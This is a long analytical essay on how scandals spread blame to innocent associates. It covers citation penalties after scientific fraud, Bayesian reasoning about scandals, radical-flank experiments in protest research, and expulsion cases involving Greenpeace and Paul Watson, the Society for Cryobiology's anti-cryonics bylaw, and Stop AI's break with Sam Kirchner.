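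Scientists may have two reasons for avoiding a field after a fraud. They may think the work is sound but fear for their reputations if they are seen using it, which wastes good research. Or they may reasonably conclude that the field is less promising, or its results less trustworthy, than they had believed, and so avoid bad research.

Each explanation has a famous example. Jan Hendrik Schön of Bell Labs faked spectacular results with transistors made from organic materials. Later work suggested that his materials could never have behaved as he described, so scientists who gave up on them were right. Woo-Suk Hwang, a South Korean biologist, falsely reported in 2005 that he had taken stem cells from a cloned human embryo. Other researchers then ignored everything in his paper, and South Korea cut its spending on stem cell research for five years. But in 2007 a Harvard team showed that some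 of his lesser claims pointed to a useful way of producing stem cells.

Azoulay, Furman and colleagues tried to distinguish between the explanations by comparing citations from companies with citations from universities. They assumed that company scientists looking for drugs care less about academic standing and more about whether a result is true. Both groups reduced their citations to the retracted papers to the same extent. But academics also cut their citations to neighbouring papers by about 5%, while company scientists hardly cut theirs at all. If the neighbouring work had really become doubtful, company scientists should have avoided it too.

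The economists considered another explanation, that companies do more applied work and so draw on different papers. They found that academics, too, kept citing neighbouring papers that a patent had cited. This can be read as evidence for doubt as the explanation, because a patent is some sign that a result works in practice, and people have less reason to question a result that others already use.

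The gap between fraud and honest mistakes also suggests fear, since a false result is equally useless whatever its cause. But fraud may be a sign that others in the field are cheating too, while a contaminated sample is usually no reason to doubt other laboratories. The economists think concern for status explains at least part of the damage, but they do not claim to know how much.

An offence unrelated to research makes a cleaner test. *Allegations of Sexual Misconduct, Accused Scientists, and Their Research* (Widmann, Rose and Chugunova, 2023) studied 212 scientists at American universities whose cases became public between 1998 and 2019. It included only allegations backed up by a further step, such as a finding of guilt, a resignation or a settlement. Citations to the scientists' earlier papers fell by 5.25% relative to other papers in the same journal issues. The published version covers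 210 scientists. According to *Does the Scientific Community Sanction Sexual Misconduct?* (Rion, 2025), that version finds a citation penalty similar in size to the one for scientific misconduct.

Nearly all of the drop in citations came from people close to the accused, who distanced themselves without announcing it. Former coauthors, who were the most likely to share the blame, cut their citations by 29%. The coauthors of those coauthors cut theirs by 8%, and more distant researchers did not react measurably. In papers by former coauthors, citations fell by 39% when the first author was a man and by 20% when the first author was a woman. Widmann and colleagues think the men were trying to avoid the suspicion that they had known and said nothing.

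Even in these cases, some readers may doubt the science because they suspect that a person who abuses students also cuts corners in the laboratory or has taken credit for other people's work. Others may want to punish the offender, a motive distinct from fear and doubt.

Asking scientists about their motives may not help, because they may not know, or may not admit, how they treat a disgraced colleague. *Citation penalties following sexual versus scientific misconduct allegations* (Maimone, Appel and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 scholars accused of sexual misconduct with 15 accused of scientific misconduct. Only those accused of sexual misconduct clearly lost citations. Yet 240 other academics surveyed for the paper said they would be more likely to cite a harasser than someone who had made up data. Thirty accused scholars are too few to overturn the larger studies of fraud.

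A better test would be to repeat a random sample of both the neighbouring experiments and the controls. If the neighbouring experiments failed more often, the doubt would be justified. Researchers could also compare downloads with citations. If scientists kept downloading the neighbouring papers as often as before but stopped citing them, fear of being seen to use them would be the more likely explanation.

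### When association is evidence

Whether the doubt is reasonable depends on how often scandals happen in communities that deserve trust. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. Let U stand for an unreliable community, R for a reliable one and S for a scandal, and read the vertical bar as "given":

P(U | S) = P(S | U) × P(U) ÷ [P(S | U) × P(U) + P(S | R) × P(R)]

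In an invented example, 20% of communities are unreliable. An unreliable community has a 10% chance of a scandal in a given period, and a reliable one has a 5% chance. Out of 1,000 communities, 20 of the 200 unreliable ones and 40 of the 800 reliable ones have a scandal. Learning that a community has had a scandal therefore raises the probability that it is unreliable from 20% to 33% (20 out of 60), but it is still twice as likely to be reliable.

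If both kinds of community had a 5% chance of a scandal, 10 unreliable communities and 40 reliable ones would have one. Ten out of 50 is 20%, the same as the observer's original estimate, so even a shocking scandal would not help the observer tell which kind of community this was.

The absence of a scandal is also evidence, though weak. In the first example, 180 of the 940 communities without a scandal are unreliable, so not having had one lowers the probability that a community is unreliable only from 20% to about 19%.

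Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger built their account of scientific reputation on the same rule, and found signs that scientists overreact to misconduct. Scientists punish misconduct more than mistakes, which makes sense if misconduct is the better sign of an unreliable researcher. But misconduct accounted for about the same share of retractions among famous scientists as among others, and that share should have been smaller if famous scientists are more reliable on average. One possible reason is that the news covers fraud by famous scientists but not mistakes such as a contaminated sample.

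Publicity distorts judgements of communities in the same way. Applying the rule requires knowing how likely an observer would be to *hear* of a scandal in each kind of community. For rationalists, that would require comparing them with similar groups, which Brennan did not attempt.

Repeated scandals count as additional evidence only if they are separate. In the example, a second, unrelated scandal would raise the probability from 33% to 50%. But the six deaths linked to the Zizians all involve one small network, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues faced the same problem, because one dishonest scientist can be behind many retractions. Their 589 retractions with worthless findings came from only 334 separate cases, so the researchers adjusted their margins of error.

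A large community will probably contain a violent offender even if its ideas make nobody more dangerous. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a violent offender, and that members offend independently of one another. A community of *n* people then has at least one offender with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is about 1% for 100 members and about 63% for 10,000.

Under the table's assumptions, unreliable communities have twice this rate of offenders and, as before, 20% of communities are unreliable. The last column gives the probability that a community is unreliable, given that it has at least one offender.

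| Members | Chance of an offender if reliable | Chance of an offender if unreliable | Probability of being unreliable, given an offender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 18% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 86% | 25% |
| 100,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 20% |

An observer learns nothing from finding one offender in a community of 100,000, because both kinds of community almost certainly have one at that size. The number of offenders per member would still be informative if observers could count the members.

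Critics and defenders of rationalism can also decide after the event who counts as part of the community, and each can choose the definition that suits them. Counting only LaSota's associates makes the community tiny and its rate of alleged violence extremely high, while counting everyone who has read LessWrong makes it so large that one violent group is not very surprising.

Members of a group can also talk one another into violence, so real offenders are not statistically independent. For a given average rate of offending, this makes a community less likely to have any offenders, but more likely to have several if it has one. A cluster of offenders is therefore better evidence about their small group than about the thousands of people around it.

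### From citations to violence and public opinion

The citation studies show that blame spreads to innocent people, but their percentages do not apply directly to a movement with a violent offshoot. Scientists who drop a citation usually know the field and can judge some of the work themselves. A voter or legislator may first hear of AI risk research through a news story about a killing, and so have no earlier opinion to weigh against it.

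Widmann and colleagues found that citations dropped by the same amount whether or not a major newspaper had covered the case, apparently because scientists heard about it from colleagues. Most people have no colleagues in AI safety to ask, so they depend on what the press and politicians tell them.

A retraction or an official finding of misconduct also settles at least part of what happened, whereas the public may argue for years after an act of political violence about the suspect's guilt, motives and ties to a movement. An average over hundreds of mostly obscure retractions is a poor guide to a single famous disaster, such as the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism.

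Even the direction of the effect may differ. Older papers that a retracted paper had cited gained about 6% in citations, perhaps because researchers who stayed in the field went back to earlier, safer work. Moderates might gain from a radical's disgrace in a similar way if people who still care about the cause turn to them instead. Experiments on protest test this better than citation counts do, because they measure support for a movement directly.

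## When radicals raise or lower support for moderates

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in the 1980s while studying who paid for the American civil rights movement. He traced donations to the seven major civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). According to Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, Haines found that white donors had given more to moderate organisations such as the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), although many people believed that Black radicals had caused a white backlash.

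The radicals in this comparison included the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which Martin Luther King led. Haines explains in *Radical Flank Effects* that a group counts as radical or moderate depending on how far outsiders see its aims, words and tactics as legitimate. The label therefore depends on the audience and on which other groups the audience knows. PauseAI looks moderate beside Stop AI but radical beside researchers who advise governments on technical standards.

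Donation records cannot show that the radicals caused the gain. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) notes that a group may turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is already winning the public's attention. Voters may also react differently from donors. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) summarises Wasow's work on the same period, which found that violent protests shifted public debate from civil rights to "social control" and moved white voters towards the Republicans. So radicals may have helped the NAACP's finances while making the laws it wanted harder to pass.

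Comparisons of whole campaigns, such as attempts to overthrow a government, are also inconclusive. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) studied armed groups alongside nonviolent campaigns and found no significant overall effect on whether the campaigns succeeded. Tompkins, in *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns* (2015), found that violent flanks helped campaigns make progress but also made repression of both radicals and moderates more likely.

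### Contrast and contamination

Radicals can raise support for moderates through *contrast*. A group that collects signatures looks reasonable beside one that throws stones, so people identify more with its members and become more willing to support it. Radicals can also lower support through *contamination*, in which people see both groups as one movement and think less of the petitioners because they dislike the stone-throwers. Psychologists call this assimilation, and Simpson and colleagues also describe it as guilt by association.

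Radicals can both raise and lower the same person's support for moderates, and a survey measures only the net effect. Simpson and colleagues found a sign of this in one of their experiments. Radical tactics made participants think that other people approved of the moderates, which raised their own support. Once the researchers controlled for this, the radicals' remaining effect on support for the moderates was negative.

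People arguing about radical protest often confuse support for the radicals with support for other groups or for the cause. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff studied reactions to the movements that used extreme tactics. In three experiments, on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests, tactics such as blocking traffic or damaging property lowered support for the movement because people identified with it less. According to the abstract of the version published in 2020, participants also supported the cause less, largely regardless of their earlier views.

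Tactics that win publicity tend to lose support, which Feinberg and his coauthors call the *activist's dilemma*. They also found that committed activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they expected these tactics to win the public over. But a group can lose support while a more moderate group gains it, so we can't infer from the dilemma how radicals affect moderates.

### Experiments on support for moderates

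Simpson and colleagues ran two online experiments with a total of 2,772 Americans. Participants read about one group whose aims and tactics varied at random, then about a second, moderate group whose description stayed the same. Apart from chance, any difference in how they rated the second group must therefore have come from what they had read about the first.

The first experiment, with 1,116 people, was about animal rights. In the radical version, activists blocked traffic, doused meat lorries with blood and entrails, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. In the moderate version, they held marches and teach-ins. Support for a second, moderate group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale after the radical version and 5.01 after the moderate one. The radical tactics reduced support for the activists who used them by about four times as much as they raised support for the moderate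 group.

In the second experiment, which had 1,656 participants and was about climate change, the radical group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the moderate group was 73.2 out of 100 when the other group was radical and 69.3 when it was peaceful. The radical group also made participants more willing to sign the moderates' petitions or attend their events.

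Psychologists often express such gaps as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. For both experiments, *d* is about 0.14. If one person were picked at random from those who had read about radicals and another from those who had not, the first would support the moderates more about 54% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

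The radicals' tactics mattered much more than their aims. Support for the moderate group did not differ significantly whether the radicals demanded an end to all fossil fuels within a year or a phase-out from cars and buildings over 15 years. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public trusts actions more than mission statements. If so, moderates gain most from radicals who differ from them mainly in methods, as Stop AI differs from PauseAI.

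Dasch and colleagues ran similar experiments in 2021, before Simpson's team had published. Their participants read an invented newspaper article about two groups. In the British experiment, with 485 people, the groups protested against a university's decision to serve less green food. When the smaller group injured a security guard and harassed people who ignored its petition, support for the peaceful larger group was 4.12 out of 7, compared with 3.36 when both groups were peaceful. This effect (*d* = 0.50) was more than three times as large as the one Simpson's team found.

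The American experiment, with 455 people, was about an anti-fracking campaign whose radicals rioted and vandalised the mayor's house. This time the moderates' gain was small (*d* = 0.16) and not statistically significant. However, the radicals had much less support when presented beside a peaceful group than beside another violent one (*d* = 0.54).

The American article described the two groups as former allies who had split over tactics, whereas the British one mentioned no shared past. Dasch and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for the different results, although the experiments also differed in country, issue and type of violence.

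Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans and found almost no effect (*d* = 0.03). The margin of error for a sample of that size is roughly 0.35 either way, so the result counts against an effect as large as 0.50, at least among Americans, but is compatible with the small gain that Simpson's team found. Kane calculated in an earlier draft that reliably detecting an effect of 0.16 would take 615 people in each group.

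The largest experiment, however, found that extreme protest did not increase support for a more moderate climate group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Some read nothing about protest, while others learned of a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. If the five conditions were equal in size, each had about 1,600 people, easily enough to detect an effect of 0.14.

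| Experiment | People | What the radicals did | Effect on support for moderates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | Blocked traffic; doused lorries with blood; some advocated violence | *d* = 0.14 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | Damaged property; threw stones at cars | *d* = 0.14 |
| Dasch and colleagues, UK | 485 | Harassed people; injured a guard | *d* = 0.50 |
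| Dasch and colleagues, US | 455 | Rioted; vandalised a house | *d* = 0.16, not significant |
| Kane, repeating the UK experiment in the US | 127 | Harassed people; injured a guard | *d* = 0.03, not significant |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, France | 8,001 | Occupied offices; blocked transport; damaged infrastructure | No gain found |

These results suggest that any gain for moderates is small and does not appear everywhere. But none of the experiments found the overall loss of support for moderates that contamination would cause.

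### Support for the cause

The effect on the cause is less clear. In the French experiment, extreme protest made people less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. More extreme actions caused larger drops. Simpson and colleagues found no such loss in either of their experiments.

Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes a study by Nylund and colleagues that compared responses to a peaceful rally and a blockade in which activists also spray-painted property. The participants were 178 psychology students in Australia and 511 people in the UK. Participants in both countries thought the disruptive activists more immoral and supported them less. Among the UK participants, who answered more detailed questions, the blockade increased concern about climate change and the intention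 to act on it, and did not reduce support for the wider movement. Whether the activists targeted a fossil fuel company or ordinary shoppers made no difference.

German studies also found that people disliked the protesters without turning against their demands. *How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion* (Saldivia Gonzatti, Schürmann and colleagues, 2026) found that blockades and symbolic attacks on art reduced sympathy for the movement but did not change support for its policies. *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) compared a protest in a park beside the transport ministry in Berlin with one that blocked the street next to it. The blockade was less popular, but support for the protesters' demands hardly changed. The study's 1,700 participants, recruited through social media and old mailing lists, were sympathetic, rating the park protest 8 out of 11 on average.

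Results may depend partly on which policy researchers ask about. Clara Vandeweerdt had people read news articles about two real protests, a Danish motorway blockade and the interruption of a televised snooker match in Britain. Readers became more likely to name climate change as a major issue, according to the University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025), and their general concern about it stayed the same. But those who read about the blockade, a protest against new motorways, became slightly more favourable to building them. A protest can therefore reduce support for its own demand without reducing concern about the wider cause, and a survey that asks only about the wider cause would not detect this.

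### Just Stop Oil

Just Stop Oil, a British group founded in 2022, demanded that the government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Its members threw soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* in October 2022. The next month they spent a week climbing the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, to stop traffic.

Social Change Lab knew about the motorway protest in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey a nationally representative sample just before it and again afterwards. 1,415 people answered both times. Over those two weeks, support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

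Just Stop Oil may not have caused that rise. Everyone surveyed lived through the same two weeks, so there was no comparison group. The annual UN climate summit, COP27, was also taking place at the time. Support for climate policies rose between the two surveys as well, and Social Change Lab attributes most of that increase to coverage of the summit. The summit could also have helped Friends of the Earth.

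Differences between individuals are better evidence. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, by 0.09 of a point for each extra point of awareness. Average awareness rose by 0.21 of a point, which at that rate would raise support by about 0.02. The link therefore accounts for only about a third of the actual rise in average support, which was about 0.06 of a point.

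Just Stop Oil may not have caused even that third, because someone who followed the news more closely that fortnight would have heard more about both groups. Social Change Lab replies that if general climate news were responsible, growing awareness of Just Stop Oil should have been associated with growing support for climate policies, and it was not. This reply is fair but incomplete, because news coverage can improve an organisation's standing without changing anyone's mind about policy. The survey also asked about the two groups one after the other, which may have sharpened the contrast between them.

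Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (2026), followed the group from its launch until it ended its disruptive protests in March 2025. They distinguished the group's effects on opinion from its effects on policy, and its effects on its demand from its effects on the movement. Two of them disclose that they have belonged to other civil disobedience groups.

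Berglund and colleagues found no sign that Just Stop Oil had turned the public or politicians against "net zero" policies, which aim to end the country's net greenhouse gas emissions. Concern about climate change stayed high throughout. Support for banning new oil and gas licences fell in mid-2023 but had recovered by February 2025. Conservative voters accounted for most of the fall, and the researchers think these voters were responding to the government's arguments about energy security rather than to the protests. In a July 2023 survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 could say roughly what it wanted.

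This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody knows how opinion would have moved without the group. The group could have slightly raised or lowered concern even though overall concern stayed stable. Berglund and colleagues are also unsure how the group affected the wider climate movement. Only 16% of the public viewed the group favourably, but the researchers did not measure whether this dislike spread to other organisations. They think the protests may have contributed to repression, since the Conservative government cited the protests to justify new laws against protest.

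Opponents did try to link moderates to the radicals. The energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called the Labour Party, which opposed new oil and gas licences, the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". The attack may have lost Labour some votes, but the party later took office and kept its policy of banning new licences.

### What decides the direction

The University of Hamburg's *How (radical) protest affects publics* summarises Chamberlain and Madsen's 2025 review of research on radical flanks. Many studies show a gain for moderates, but a loss becomes more likely when radicals use violence. Moderates can benefit even if the public dislikes the radicals, as long as people find the radicals' concerns understandable and don't see their actions as crossing a moral line, as violence against people does.

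Violence against people is not always enough to hurt moderates. In the British study by Dasch and colleagues, the radicals injured a guard, yet the moderates gained more support than in any of the other experiments.

Studies of real events, which Dasch and colleagues also summarise, give more reason for caution. An unexpected riot in Barcelona reduced support for the anti-austerity movement, and Green parties won fewer votes where environmental sabotage had happened nearby. But in 2020, conservatives were more likely to support the main policy goals of Black Lives Matter if nearby protests had been a mix of peaceful and violent. These studies mostly measured support for a whole movement or party, not for a separate moderate group, which may partly explain why their results differ.

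How clearly people can tell the groups apart probably matters as much as violence does. The moderates in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues did not publicly dissociate themselves from the radicals. The researchers think doing so could have increased the moderates' gain in support. They also suggest that the gain might shrink, or even become a loss, if opponents persuaded the public that the groups were really one.

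Social Change Lab, writing for effective altruists who feared that radical tactics would taint a field, thought that moderates were most likely to benefit from radicals in large movements where the factions clearly differ. Most British people already knew of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Far fewer people could name a moderate AI safety group, so after an attack such as the one on Sam Altman's home, they may have no moderates to compare the attacker with.

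The evidence is mixed on whether these effects depend on people's prior sympathy for the cause. In the American experiment by Dasch and colleagues, support for moderates rose significantly only among people who already cared about the environment, but the difference between them and other participants was not significant. Saldivia Gonzatti and colleagues found that confrontational protest reduced support for the movement mainly on the left, because support on the right was already low. However, Simpson and colleagues found the same gain for moderates among Republicans, Democrats and independents.

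News coverage affects whether the public hears what protesters want or only that they broke the law. A German study by Meyer and colleagues compared reports on two climate groups. Reports on Fridays for Future, known for its marches, usually mentioned its demands, while those on Last Generation, which blocked roads, focused on extremism and crime. Berglund and colleagues found that 31% of the Daily Mail's print articles on Just Stop Oil contained at least one word such as "zealots", "clowns" or "idiot". The newspaper covered people who sawed down cameras in protest at a London charge on polluting cars much more favourably, so its hostility to Just Stop Oil was not simply a reaction to lawbreaking.

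Hostile wording in news reports about a protest may not, by itself, do much to reduce support for the cause. Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026), in *Do Words Matter?*, let 1,907 people in Britain earn up to £2 by counting zeros and then choose whether to give some of it to a climate charity. People who had read a negative report on a protest gave slightly less than those who had read a neutral one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reading one article is also very different from seeing hostile headlines for years.

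### Fictional articles and short delays

Most of these experiments used invented groups or news reports so that only the protest varied. This also makes contrast more likely, because participants in the experiments on moderates read about both groups in one sitting, under separate names and often in similar detail. Bechtoldt and colleagues point out that in everyday life people may see a single report of one protest, with no mention of a moderate group. The news can also cover a real arson attack for a week without mentioning the moderates' petition.

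Participants also answered within minutes, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge favours contrast because both groups are still fresh in their minds. After a few months, someone may remember only that "climate activists" threw stones and think of this when a moderate group asks for a donation. Researchers could test this by describing the radicals in one session and the moderates in another several weeks later.

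No one in these fictional articles exploited the violence, either. A real politician can spend years repeating the connection between moderates and radicals while the moderates keep denying it. Most participants also only said what they would do, whereas the donors Haines studied gave money to groups they could already tell apart.

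## Expelling members and barring them by rule

Simpson and colleagues suspected that radicals would help moderates more if the moderates publicly dissociated themselves from them. Expulsion is the clearest way to do this, but it requires an organisation with members and someone with the power to remove them. Harvard could dismiss Timothy Leary, and organisers could keep Ziz LaSota out of rationalist events, but nobody could expel Leary from psychedelic research or LaSota from rationalism.

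### Greenpeace, Sea Shepherd and Paul Watson

Paul Watson, a Canadian activist, joined Greenpeace in 1971 for its second voyage against American nuclear tests in Alaska and became one of its leaders. He came to believe that passive protest did not work, and that force against property was justified if it protected life and hurt nobody. In March 1977, during a protest against the seal hunt in Canada's Gulf of St Lawrence, he seized a hunter's club and threw it into the water. EBSCO's *Watson Founds the Sea Shepherd Conservation Society* gives this as the reason Greenpeace expelled him, since its policy ruled out such direct action.

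The leadership voted 11 to 1 to remove Watson, who cast the only vote against. Greenpeace's own account, *Paul Watson*, quotes a more personal explanation from Bob Hunter, another early leader. Hunter admired Watson's courage but complained that he pushed others aside and had gone round Greenpeace's other offices "acting out the role of mutineer". Watson may have been removed both for breaking a rule and for being divisive, but only the first reason helps with guilt by association, because it shows outsiders what the group will not do rather than just that its leaders have fallen out.

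Watson founded Sea Shepherd the same year. In 1986 its members sank two Icelandic whaling ships in Reykjavik harbour by opening their sea valves. They sank another whaling ship in 1992 and badly damaged one in a Norwegian port in 1994. All four ships later went back to whaling.

Greenpeace has never sunk a whaling ship, but it complains that people have wrongly blamed it for Sea Shepherd's actions, often to damage its reputation for non-violence. The expulsion therefore did not stop guilt by association, but it gave Greenpeace a good reply, because the vote to expel came before Sea Shepherd sank anything.

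The two groups also disagree about what violence is. Watson says no Sea Shepherd action has ever harmed anyone. Greenpeace answers that holding a gun to someone's head is violent even if nobody gets hurt, and it also counts dropping cables to foul a ship's propeller in Antarctic waters as violence. When both groups had ships in the Southern Ocean, Watson publicly asked Greenpeace for the location of the Japanese whaling fleet. Greenpeace refused, saying it would be responsible for anything Sea Shepherd did with the information. It also feared that violence would cause a nationalist backlash in Japan, where support for whaling was falling.

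In 1991 Greenpeace and Sea Shepherd agreed to stop criticising each other in public, but according to Greenpeace, Watson and Sea Shepherd kept attacking it. Watson says he co-founded Greenpeace, which calls him only an early member. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Paul Watson* attributes Greenpeace's denial to the feud.

Watson eventually became too confrontational for Sea Shepherd as well. In 2012 Interpol issued a Red Notice for his arrest at Japan's request, over incidents with the whaling fleet two years earlier. In RNZ's *He's walked the plank* (2022), he said that Sea Shepherd's American branch asked him to leave its board in 2019 because it could not insure its directors while the notice was in force. In June 2022 the branch said it would now concentrate on science and work with governments, and he resigned. Its new science director told the magazine *Science* that he would not have taken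 the job if Watson had still been in charge.

That September the international umbrella body, Sea Shepherd Global, dismissed Watson from its board by email, citing a conflict of interest. In *Open Message to Sea Shepherd Supporters from Captain Paul Watson*, Watson (2022) objected that neither he nor at least one other of the six directors had heard of any meeting or vote. In the Captain Paul Watson Foundation's *Where to from here*, he wrote that Greenpeace "at least had the decency" to hold a discussion and a vote.

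The boards controlled Sea Shepherd, so being its founder did not protect Watson. He says the American branch also threatened to sue him if he used its name or the logo he had designed. He responded much as he had in 1977, by starting a new group, which he named after himself so that nobody could take it away. The Captain Paul Watson Foundation has since confronted Icelandic whalers. It reports that its crew have all been deported and that one of its ships, the *Bandero*, remains seized.

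### The cryobiologists' bylaw

The Society for Cryobiology wrote a rule against a whole practice, cryonics, whereas Greenpeace's board removed one man. Cryobiologists study the effects of cold on living things, and their work has made it possible to store frozen embryos. Cryonicists freeze people who have just died in the hope that future medicine will revive them, a hope many transhumanists share.

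*Cold War* (Darwin, 1991) is the fullest account of the dispute. Mike Darwin is a cryonicist who describes himself as one of the "generals" in a war with the cryobiologists. He quotes letters and minutes, but some of his claims come from anonymous informants.

Cryobiologists and cryonicists got on fairly well at first. In 1968 Arthur Rowe, later one of the sternest critics of cryonics, advised a New York group on how to freeze its first patient. Several cryobiologists sat on the cryonicists' scientific advisory council, but by about 1970 colleagues had pressed all of them to resign.

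At the society's annual meeting in June 1981, a session chairman invited Darwin to show slides of how cryonicists freeze a patient. Only about 15 people attended, but a rumour spread that the slides had shown severed heads, which Darwin denies. According to one informant, the society's officers sought a formal ban because they worried about what would have happened if a reporter had been there.

Harold Meryman, the society's president, drafted a policy against "cadaver freezing" that September. Cryonics (1982), a newsletter for cryonicists, reported that the board argued about the subject for several hours the following March. An earlier issue of Cryonics had predicted that a ban would fail, because several board members thought it indefensible or unnecessary.

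In July 1982 Meryman tried to pass new bylaws at a business meeting without a quorum of directors. Jerry Leaf, a member who was also a cryonicist, objected, and the society instead mailed ballots to all its members, who approved the bylaws by an overwhelming majority. Leaf's objection therefore gave the ban more legitimacy than it would have had if Meryman had passed it at the meeting.

Under the new bylaw, the governors could refuse, suspend or expel anyone whose conduct they thought "detrimental to the Society", including anyone who engaged in or promoted "any practice or application of freezing deceased persons in anticipation of their reanimation". The Society for Cryobiology's *Bylaws* (1995) required two-thirds of all governors in office to vote for such action, and gave the member 14 days' written notice of the grounds and a chance to reply in writing. These were better safeguards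 than Watson describes at Sea Shepherd Global. But the word "promote" made the rule very broad, because a cryobiologist who had never frozen anyone could lose membership for recommending cryonics.

Darwin lists the society's offences at length but names nobody the board expelled under the bylaw. He describes other forms of pressure. In 1985 the board ordered the society's journal not to publish two abstracts by cryonicists. The abstracts were about cooling dogs and replacing their blood, not freezing the dead, and the cryonicists agreed to a request from the society's president and treasurer to leave out their affiliations and sources of funding. The board voted ten to none, with one abstention, that publication would harm the society.

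Peter Mazur, a director, explained the board's fears in a letter to the society's lawyer about a year later. He thought cryonics had no scientific validity, and that a connection with it would damage cryobiologists' careers and drive members away. Younger members had already complained. Their worry was reasonable if cryobiology is like the fields Hussinger and Pellens studied, where the least-cited scientists lost most from a link to an offender. But Mazur also feared lawsuits from people the society excluded, and the society's insurance for directors and officers was about to cost five times as much.

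Mazur wrote that people who only privately supported cryonics, and otherwise behaved as normal cryobiologists, did not cause much concern. The society therefore cared more about public association than about belief, and members who supported cryonics had good reason to hide it. Darwin describes one prominent researcher who wore his cryonics bracelet on his ankle to avoid comment. In 1981 his supervisor, also a director of the society, reportedly threatened to fire him unless he gave up his association with cryonics and his plans to be frozen.

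The bylaw did not make the distinction between cryobiology and cryonics clear to the public. Darwin wrote in 1991 that people looking for information about cryonics still often contacted the society or individual cryobiologists first. Even a senior member could be unclear about the rule. When Darwin said on television in 1989 that the society barred cryonicists, its vice-president, James Southard, replied that this was "not true" and that the society would not exclude anyone doing genuine science. The bylaw allowed the governors to exclude cryonicists but did not require them to.

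Darwin blames the cryobiologists for slowing the growth of cryonics and so causing deaths, which assumes that cryonics works. The bylaw itself probably had little effect on recruitment, since few potential customers would have known about it, and well-known cryobiologists were already saying in public that cryonics could not succeed. But it seems to have made cryonicists angrier. They debated cryobiologists more aggressively and threatened legal action over accusations of fraud, and the accusations then mostly stopped.

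He also argues that cryobiology missed out on money and talented recruits that cryonics would have brought it. This is plausible, because some cryobiologists had accepted cryonicists' money in the 1960s. But cryonicists had little to give then, and nobody can know how many other scientists or donors would have stayed away if the society had welcomed cryonicists.

The society removed the bylaw in December 2017, after 35 years, and replaced it with a position statement in 2018. Under the statement, what happens to a person's body after death is a personal choice, not a matter of society policy. The society still calls storing the dead for later revival "an act of speculation or hope, not science", because nobody knows how to revive a whole mammal after freezing it. It now rejects the claim without threatening to expel the people who believe it, a narrower form of boundary work.

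### PauseAI, Stop AI and the OpenAI lockdown

According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, PauseAI does not allow its members to do anything illegal. By Holly Elmore's account, she removed Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter over this rule, and they founded Stop AI in 2024.

Stop AI was more confrontational but officially nonviolent. In February 2025 members blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and police arrested several of them. At another protest there, KALW (2026) recorded Kirchner saying that anyone guilty of trying to build superintelligent AI should be tried for "the attempted murder of everybody on Earth". He didn't call for violence, but someone who believes this could easily see violence as self-defence.

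That October the group elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko and wanted a more hopeful message. Hall and another organiser, Wynd Kaufmyn, said that Kirchner walked out of a planning meeting in mid-November after an argument about the wording for a demonstration. According to Hall, Kirchner demanded access to the group's funds that evening and punched him several times in the head when he refused. Hall said that Kirchner apologised the next day but told him, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me."

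Members called the police, but nothing came of it, and the group decided to expel Kirchner. When he missed a court hearing over the blockade, members went to his flat and found it unlocked and empty, with his phone and laptop still there. They alerted the police again and warned AI companies that he might be dangerous.

On Friday 21 November 2025 Kirchner posted online that he was no longer part of Stop AI. Later that day OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside. Goldman later reported that callers had told police Kirchner was threatening to go to several of the company's offices to "murder people". *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist* (Matrice Jacobine, 2025) quotes an internal message that described him as being "from StopAI", though he had already left. It also reproduces Stop AI's statement that he had "betrayed our core values" by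 assaulting another member.

Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, when the attack on Sam Altman's home renewed reporters' interest in both groups. Stop AI then said it had removed Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025, but outsiders could easily have missed Reichstadter's removal. A press release quoted in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* had listed him among the "Stop AI defendants" due to speak outside the court on 21 November. In 2026, Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* still called him a Stop AI activist in a photo caption.

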